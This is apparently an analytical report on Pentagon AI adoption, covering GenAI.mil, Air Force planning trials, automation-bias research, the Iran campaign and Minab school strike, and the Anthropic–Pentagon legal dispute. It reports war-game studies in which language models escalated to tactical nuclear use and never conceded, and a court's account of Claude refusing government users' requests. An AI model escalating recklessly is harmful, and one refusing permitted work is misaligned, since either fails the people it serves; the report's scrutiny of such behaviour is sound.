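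### What users say

One US official with access to GenAI.mil said the department should "not oversell where we are in the AI journey". The official pays for Claude at home and told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with it produced as much work as four hours on government systems.

The official blamed the platform's limits more than its models. GenAI.mil has no API access, the official said. An API, or application programming interface, lets other software send requests to a model without anyone typing them into a chat window. With an API, a programmer could have the model sort 500 maintenance records overnight and put the results in a spreadsheet. The official also couldn't use GenAI.mil inside an email inbox, so anyone who wants help with a message has to copy it into the chat and copy the answer back.

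The official's third complaint, "I can't build agents", seems to conflict with the launch of Agent Designer in March. The official may not have known about the tool, but probably meant agents that can work across other programs, as they can on a home computer.

The estimates of 20 minutes and four hours come from one person and have the same weaknesses as Michael's estimates of 200 hours and five hours. The official presumably does different work at home, without sensitive data or a government computer's security software. But someone who already uses AI well is a good judge of what the platform lacks, and the department could add API access and email integration.

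A second, more positive official uses AI for "anything I can" but admits it is imperfect. This official won't look at the team's work until they have run it through AI at least once, partly to make them learn. The Navy has likewise made GenAI.mil its "mandated platform", a spokesperson told DefenseScoop in February. Such rules may help people discover new uses, but they also make high use weaker evidence that the tool is useful. For example, someone who runs an already good memo through a chatbot only to satisfy the boss adds to the usage figures but spends extra time.

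Opinions had been just as divided in the first weeks. One senior Army official told DefenseScoop that Gemini was one of the best models the military had given them, if not the best. A defense official said people were "furious" that GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use it until someone explained exactly which tasks it was for. These views date from December 2025, before the platform had agents, ChatGPT or Grok, so they are a poor guide to what users think now.

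Some of those early users also asked whether they should rely on it for tasks like the risk assessment before a day at the rifle range or the weather analysis before a drone flight. Both are routine paperwork of the kind GenAI.mil is meant to speed up, but an unnoticed mistake could injure someone.

### Audits and outside research

No public audit appears to have examined GenAI.mil's effects. On 29 June, the DoW Office of Inspector General announced its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), which will check whether officials have acted on the recommendations in five earlier reports. One of these reports covers how the CDAO governs and buys AI, and two are about quantum technology. The announcement doesn't mention GenAI.mil.

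The Government Accountability Office has studied how 12 federal agencies use generative AI. It could review official lists of AI uses from only 11, because the Defense Department is exempt from the rule that requires such lists. Outsiders therefore have no full list of the department's AI uses and can't easily tell whether the examples officials give are typical.

Research on AI and office work in general suggests smaller gains than the officials' best cases. *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, from the Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, estimates a potential productivity gain of up to 17% across military and civilian functions, but does not measure what GenAI.mil has achieved. Analysts cited by Rogelberg found that AI was saving workers up to an hour a day, but that productivity had risen modestly or not at all because too few people used it.

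A 17% gain is consistent with much larger savings on individual tasks. A staff officer who spends four hours of a 40-hour week drafting documents and cuts that time by 90% saves 3.6 hours, or 9% of the week. To save much more, the department would have to change the meetings, reviews and approvals that fill the rest of the officer's week, which is what Hegseth means by "AI-first".

The department is already testing AI agents on its own security approvals. Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said on 30 June that such an approval, called an authorization to operate, can take up to two years and that generative AI could write much of the paperwork. These approvals would be a good place to measure the benefit, because each has a start and end date and security staff could check a sample of the documents for errors.

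## Whether faster analysis leads to better military decisions

AI has made some military analysis faster, cutting certain steps from minutes or hours to seconds in Air Force trials and in the war with Iran. There is much less evidence that commanders make better decisions as a result. Almost all of it concerns experimental planning tools and the Maven targeting-support system, and very little concerns GenAI.mil.

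AI can affect a decision's speed, its accuracy and the judgment of the person who makes it. If a tool finds a missile launcher in ten seconds instead of an hour, an officer can decide sooner. But if the tool relied on a photograph from last year, the launcher may be gone and the answer wrong. And if the display looks so polished that the officer stops asking how old the photographs are, the officer's judgment has worsened, even when the tool is right.

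### Air Force trials of planning tools

The Air Force has run the most direct comparison so far. In a 2025 series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), it gave AI tools and military staff the same planning problems. Six companies and one Air Force team built the tools.

| Trial | Task | AI tools | Military staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
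| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Choose a weapon and an aircraft or other platform for a target | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in about 16 minutes |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan an operation, such as an airstrike or moving aircraft from a damaged base | Under a minute, with 97% of the best tool's plans workable | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans workable |

In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave the DASH 2 figures and said that not all of the AI's plans were workable. A tool might, for example, pick a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under thick cloud. According to the department, the software was about as accurate as the staff, and one change to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

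Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. No commander can read 300 plans in a crisis, so a person or a program has to rank them, and the commander's decision then depends heavily on how good the ranking is.

DASH 3 produced the more impressive result. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, reported that the best AI tool beat American, Canadian and British staff on both speed and quality. But this compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. The article doesn't give the weaker tools' scores or the number of participants, or explain how the graders decided that a plan was workable.

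Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, listed more caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). He had deliberately put the staff under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. They had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, and some forgot or misremembered it under pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool, meanwhile, had cleaned up all the data and adjusted every spreadsheet so that its software could read them.

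DASH 3 also did not fully test the weakness Claude had described. The simulation could not handle weather properly, so organizers announced its effects themselves, such as an airfield closure. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for real operations, and that drawing up possible plans is only one of 13 steps toward an order that units can carry out.

The trials are strong evidence that AI can draft plans faster than people, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because the best result came from comparing one well-prepared tool with people doing an unfamiliar task. A fairer test would use real data, experienced planners and the kind of problem those planners handle every week.

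The published results provide even less evidence on judgment. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, was skeptical at first but came to trust the tools more, although she described some of their plans as "about 80% solutions". The results don't include how often participants found the faults in such plans.

### When people follow bad advice

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon adviser, tested this kind of judgment with a simpler task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. They looked for automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

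Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and had to identify it as their own side's or the enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a suggestion, sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers described the system or analyst as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then keep their answer or change it. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew more were better at judging when to rely on it.

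In May 2025 researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the cadets with 702 people from the original study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to the AI's answer an estimated 8% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18% for the other group.

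This is encouraging for the department, but the groups differed in other ways. In the practice rounds, the public identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing, while the cadets identified 77%. The public therefore had more reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a gap after adjusting for practice scores, so skill at the task probably isn't the whole explanation. The cadets also took the test three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI much more familiar.

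The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 44–45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than over-trust. That figure is probably too high. It should cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of rounds counted roughly matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. The figure therefore probably includes many rounds in which the participant and the AI were both right from the start.

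The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was extensively tested as when it was still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). A careful user should give more weight to a better-tested tool, but can do so only by knowing how well it has been tested. The department publishes little about this, so a GenAI.mil user may have no good basis for deciding how much to trust a model.

More accurate tools can make over-trust worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. A planner who would keep checking a tool that produces three bad plans in every ten may stop checking one that produces only three in a hundred, as the best tool in DASH 3 did.

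Rejecting good advice can be just as deadly. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Identifying a silhouette is very different from reading a persuasive page of analysis from a chatbot. The cadets also lacked the experience of officers, and no lives depended on their answers. The experiment could not test errors of omission, in which people miss a danger because the system did not flag it. Those errors may matter more in a headquarters where software determines which reports an officer sees first.

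### Language models in war games

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simple simulated conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues gave a US-China crisis scenario to language models and national security experts. The models were more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by changes in how the scenario was presented. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

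*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested more recent models. Kenneth Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. Its options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

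Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. None of the three models chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing badly.

The effect of deadlines is probably the most important result for a military user. Against rivals, GPT-5.2 played cautiously and lost all four games without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Claude did worse with deadlines, winning two of six games, compared with all six without them.

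Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the change. The study also had only 21 games, and because no people played the same scenarios, the results can't show whether human leaders would have done better. The models were playing to win a fictional crisis, which is very different from summarizing reports for an officer. GPT-5.2 is also older than the version ChatGPT Mil launched with.

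Still, a staff officer in a hurry will probably mention the deadline when asking a model for options. If that alone makes the options more aggressive, the officer could mistake an effect of the wording for an assessment of the enemy. The officer could easily check for this by repeating the question without the deadline or by asking a second model.

### AI in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours. US forces used Maven to identify and rank targets. *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, a Washington Institute paper by Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, gives a total of more than 13,000 targets hit within 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds.

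The number of targets is a poor measure of what AI contributed, because militaries usually plan the first day's strikes long before a war starts and the total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles they have. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research that is more informative about efficiency. In it, 20 people from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. This suggests that Maven saves a great deal of labor, but not that the 20 people chose better targets.

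Claude ran inside Maven at the time, and accounts of its role differ. The Washington Post reported that the two systems together suggested hundreds of targets with precise locations, according to the Washington Examiner. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude did not directly create targets but helped identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest can become a target once an officer approves it. Claude may not have been the only model involved. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government has since said in a lawsuit that it used Grok to enable strikes on Iran.

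The best wartime case for speed involves protecting aircraft. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that an AI tool had cut the time to get threat intelligence into the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that he credited the tool with saving many aircraft in the campaign the US calls Operation Epic Fury. His claim is plausible even without a published count, because a warning about a missile battery is of little use half an hour after the aircraft has flown past it, and a false alarm usually causes only a detour.

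The war as a whole is much weaker evidence for decision superiority. Cooper said US forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days. But Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and ships in the Strait of Hormuz by late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Cooper had reportedly warned in July that the target list was mostly used up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

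Feldstein is right that a count of targets can't show whether hitting them serves a purpose. But it's unfair to blame software for the whole outcome. Political leaders chose the war's aims, and a slower campaign with the same aims might have gone no better. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) presents the war as another failure of strategic air power, which has often disappointed its supporters, with or without AI.

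### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, and one report in May put the figure at about 180.

The evidence that the US was responsible is strong, although the government has not formally accepted blame. The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack from video, other public material and interviews, and reported that at least one American missile hit the school. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry found the US responsible. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

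Press reports mostly blame outdated intelligence. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* cites a Bloomberg report that military databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard after it had become a school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated data shows the military failed to take all feasible precautions. O'Connor writes that reports citing US officials have also mentioned ignored warnings and overreliance on AI.

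Whether AI contributed is still in dispute. In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was unlikely to be new technology and was probably a kind of human error common in war. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because software that relies on a database may recommend a school as a target if someone mistakenly listed it there as a military facility.

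Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), but software can work as designed and still help people act on a bad record faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). His answer may be honest, since a supplier often can't see how the military uses its model on a classified network, but it leaves Claude's role unresolved.

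The department could answer much of this, but as of 26 November it had not published the findings of its investigation. Hegseth announced the formal investigation in March, and Reuters (2026) described it as an administrative inquiry that usually includes sworn statements or interviews and can lead to discipline. Lawmakers cited by KEYT said the general in charge submitted a first version in April and Central Command then held on to it. Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

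Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information and recheck planned targets before a strike. Maven still can't correct the official databases by itself, so someone has to fix the records it flags.

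These changes are a good argument for using AI to improve accuracy. Software can compare thousands of target records with recent photographs, which people rarely have time to do. But the changes also suggest that before Minab, the military had put more effort into finding targets quickly than into checking whether old ones were still valid. Larry Lewis, who has advised the government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and therefore don't get them.

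### What human control means in practice

Hegseth was describing who gives the final approval when he told the Senate that "humans make decisions". Pentagon officials also stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes. In October David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab too. If he is right, having a human make the final decision did not prevent that strike.

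The control that human approval provides depends on what the reviewer can check. Suppose 20 officers divide 1,000 proposed targets among themselves and each work 12 hours. They have about 14 minutes per target, enough to look at the date of a photograph and ask a question. If software raises the number of proposals to 5,000 and nobody adds reviewers, they have less than three minutes. A human still decides on each target, but with much less thought.

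Feldstein warns that reviewers already have very little time, but reports of this kind can be wrong. According to early accounts of Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza, operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect and write that the system's use instead reflected how much certainty commanders required. Setting that threshold gives commanders a great deal of control before any individual target comes up. A full account of human control would therefore include the threshold, who chose it and how much time reviewers had.

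The department's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must review most new weapons of this kind before development and again before the military fields them. The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation.

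It is unclear whether the department has revised the directive under Hegseth, although his order to update AI policy makes a revision plausible.

Even unchanged, the directive would probably do little about a case like Minab. It is written for weapons that choose their own targets, while Maven recommends targets to people. A missile that flies to coordinates an officer has approved is not autonomous under the directive, even if software suggested them. The laws of war still require the officer to take feasible precautions, but the directive's special reviews probably don't cover the software that influenced the decision.

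### Measurements that would settle the question

The department could settle much of this with its own tests. To measure accuracy, it could have experienced staffs write plans with and without an AI tool, then have officers grade the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. The results should cover the average tool as well as the best one, and include the time people spent correcting the AI's plans.

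Testers could measure reviewers' judgment by planting known mistakes in a tool's recommendations, such as a three-year-old photograph or a clinic labeled as a barracks, and counting how many the reviewers catch. They could give reviewers two minutes per target, then repeat the test with twenty. If reviewers caught far fewer mistakes in two minutes, commanders would know how fast reviews can go before the human check stops working.

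In real operations, the department could record the age of the intelligence behind each strike, how long someone reviewed it, how often reviewers rejected a recommendation and what the strike hit. Lewis says that without checking the effects afterward, nobody can tell whether the tools make things better or worse. Central Command could start now by comparing how many outdated targets its staff caught before and after the changes to Maven.

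An evaluation of whether faster analysis improves military decisions would need to measure both the error rate and the total number of errors. If a tool halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong building but lets the military strike ten times as many targets, the military hits five times as many wrong buildings.

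## Who decides what the military may do with the models

The "any lawful use" clause in Hegseth's January strategy stops suppliers from setting their own limits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The department then shut the company out of its contracts as a security risk, and the two sides have been in court since March 2026.

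### The department's case

The department argues that limits on the military should come from elected officials and the law, not from an AI company whose head nobody elected. When Hegseth broke with Anthropic, he accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. The institute argued that a supplier who can withhold a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, can put operations at risk without meaning to sabotage them.

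As an example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. If drones were closing in on a ship, the crew couldn't wait for someone at Anthropic to answer. That is a good reason to reject such an arrangement, but it doesn't show that Anthropic wanted to approve operations. The company had offered the exceptions to make its limits more flexible. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role.

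A single standard is also simpler for users, who would have to learn three sets of rules if each of the three companies on GenAI.mil set its own limits.

But voters have less control under "any lawful use" than the department's argument implies, because the department's own lawyers help decide what is lawful, often in secret. Hegseth can also rewrite department policies, including the directive on autonomous weapons, without a vote in Congress.

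### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defended the two limits on different grounds.

Anthropic told the department that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Much of privacy law controls how the government gets information. How much the government could do with that information used to depend on how many analysts it had, and a language model largely removes that constraint. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported the company on this point in a brief that described how much data the department and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI tools to it (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

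Amodei's claim about weapons concerned the limits of his product. He told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. A company can state such a limit without trying to run the war, just as a helicopter maker can state a maximum load, and the company that trained a model probably knows a lot about how it fails.

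Anthropic's expertise gives the department a strong reason to listen to it, but less reason to let it decide, since the department could run its own tests. On surveillance, Anthropic's engineers can explain what Claude can do, but how closely the government may watch its citizens is a political question. Amodei's best reply is that a company may normally choose what it sells. The department could buy from someone else, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch.

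### How the talks failed

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, including on classified networks. Anthropic's terms for the department always contained both limits, but they allowed Claude to be used for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The department gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the CDAO awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

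The dispute began that fall, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department insisted that the terms allow "all lawful uses". Claude had been approved for IL5 data since June, so security concerns probably did not keep it off the platform.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

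Amodei refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, even activity unrelated to defense. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

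### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two separate laws, and so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Protects the military's national security systems | Protects federal agencies' information technology |
| Whose sabotage counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
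| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco had already temporarily blocked the government's actions in March. In August she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law gave Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott the company.

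Lin was especially skeptical of the claimed security risk. Michael had warned that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during an operation. But the company showed that it can't access a model once the department has it, and the government did not rebut this. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin pointed out that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. She also noted that the whole official rationale was a four-page memo Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the outcome.

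The D.C. Circuit came to the opposite conclusion under the other law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and more than once these had stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed. Katsas rejected the First Amendment claim because, in his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its opinions.

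Lin's account makes both incidents look less serious. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The overseas dispute came from a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier, and Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection to the operation. This is weak evidence that Claude would fail in combat. But the D.C. Circuit applied a law that covers "any person", so the department didn't have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. That difference probably explains part of the split.

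Katsas's reasoning could affect other suppliers, because AI companies commonly train their models to refuse some requests. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The company argued in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

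The court does not appear to have answered as of early December. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because that court has overturned rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. In the San Francisco case, the government appealed the March temporary order, as Anthropic's brief (2026) notes, but no appeal of the August judgment appears to be public.

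For now, the department and its contractors can't use Claude for Pentagon work. This ban is much narrower than the boycott Hegseth announced. The Justice Department told the San Francisco court that the designation challenged there did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

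Neither ruling prevents the department from insisting on "any lawful use". Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, so it could have simply ended the contract. The courts disagree about how far it may go in punishing a company that refuses.

### What the other companies accepted

Of the eight companies in the May agreements, only OpenAI appears to have published any of its contract language for classified work, and it has released only the main clauses.

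| Company | Permitted uses | Control of safety systems | Contract text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (before the ban) | Many military uses, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic trained the model but couldn't see or block requests | Described in court records |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with added terms on surveillance and weapons | OpenAI | Main clauses published |
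| Google | "All lawful use" | Google, but it reportedly adjusts settings at the government's request | Unpublished |
| SpaceX, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Unknown | Unknown | Unpublished |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as a social credit system. The contract language on weapons is weaker than the red line, because it bars the model from independently directing them only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It therefore adds little to existing restrictions.

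OpenAI relies more on where its models run. It provides them only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. This is plausible because an enemy can jam a drone's connection, but a weapon with a reliable link could in principle use a model in the cloud.

OpenAI also says its contract holds the department to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the department couldn't loosen the limits later by changing its own rules. The published clauses give a date for the weapons directive but not for the surveillance rules, so the claim is easier to confirm for weapons, although unpublished parts of the contract may cover both.

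OpenAI appears to have more technical control than Anthropic had. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems, runs software that checks for misuse, and has staff with security clearances involved. The version of Claude that the department used recorded risk scores, but Anthropic couldn't see them and the software couldn't intervene. If the department's main fear was that a supplier could interfere with a model in use, OpenAI's terms should have worried it more. The department probably cared at least as much about the principle that it could use the models for "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI accepted those words.

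Google's deal, reported in late April, seems to give the department more freedom. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* confirmed the "all lawful use" wording through a source and cited a report by The Information that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that the company "can't veto usage". A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Without seeing the contract, outsiders can't tell whether that commitment is binding.

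### An example: location data bought from a broker

Suppose a military intelligence office thinks a foreign spy is watching a naval base in Virginia. The office buys location records for 500,000 phones in the area from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data. It asks a model to find every phone that has repeatedly stopped near the base and identify where its owner lives and works. Most of the owners are Americans.

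The law probably allows this. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the department, told Congress in 2021 that it didn't think the ruling applied to data it could buy. The office would still need an authorized intelligence purpose, such as catching a spy, and would have to follow rules on keeping information about Americans. An analyst working by hand might trace a few dozen phones a week, while a model could trace thousands in a day. The same rules apply to both, which is what Anthropic means when it says the law has not caught up.

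**OpenAI's terms** probably forbid the search, but only because the company changed them. The clause it published on 28 February ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and a search with a written purpose is arguably constrained. On 2 March, OpenAI added language against "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with "commercially acquired" personal data, which describes the search quite well. The department could reply that it was deliberately tracking a spy and that any tracking of Americans was incidental. OpenAI's safety systems might flag the search, and the company could end the contract over a violation.

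The new wording is stricter than Anthropic's in one way. Anthropic's ban on "mass surveillance" would probably cover tracking half a million phones but not tracking one American, while OpenAI's terms have no such threshold. They also bar the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, from using the service without a new agreement.

**An unrestricted "lawful use" clause** allows the search if the department's lawyers approve it. The supplier has no say and may never find out. Such a clause also makes OpenAI's terms less effective, because an office that can't run the search on ChatGPT could try another company's model.

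### What Congress has done

A limit set by Congress would apply to every supplier's model, and it would automatically apply under an "any lawful use" clause. It would also address the department's objection that nobody elected Anthropic. So far, Congress has mostly asked for reports, standards and committees.

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets military policy, contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Many were meant to speed up adoption. Others required the department to create a standard way of assessing its AI models and a steering committee on advanced AI. The department can still waive its directive on autonomous weapons, but Section 1061 requires it to tell Congress when it does, including which weapon is involved, why, and for how long, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

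Lawmakers have proposed further measures for fiscal 2027. In June, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to the Senate bill intended to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved it along with other AI rules (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). According to the committee, the bill would also let the department set up a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and an update to the policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

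Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to go further with a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, so that operators have at least a few seconds to think before approving an attack. Five seconds might prevent a reflexive approval but is too short to check whether the intelligence behind a target is out of date.

None of the fiscal 2027 proposals appears to be law yet. The House passed its bill in July, but by mid-October the Senate's version had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). As of early December, no final text appears to be public. Even if Kelly's provision becomes law, it would not affect the search of phone records in Virginia, because it covers only lethal force.

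## What the effort costs and what Congress has funded

For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the department asked Congress for $46 billion for AI computing and more than $50 billion for drones and other autonomous systems. Nearly all of that money depends on a special budget bill that Congress had not passed by early December. The department's contracts with AI companies are much smaller, and those with public values are capped at $200 million each. The department has not published a price for GenAI.mil.

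Most of the large sums linked to the AI-first strategy are budget requests, which are only what the president would like Congress to provide. An appropriation is firmer because it is a law that lets the department spend a set amount. The department then has to obligate the money, which means committing it to a contract or other expense. A contract ceiling is the most the department may spend under a contract, and actual spending can be far less.

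### What the AI companies can earn

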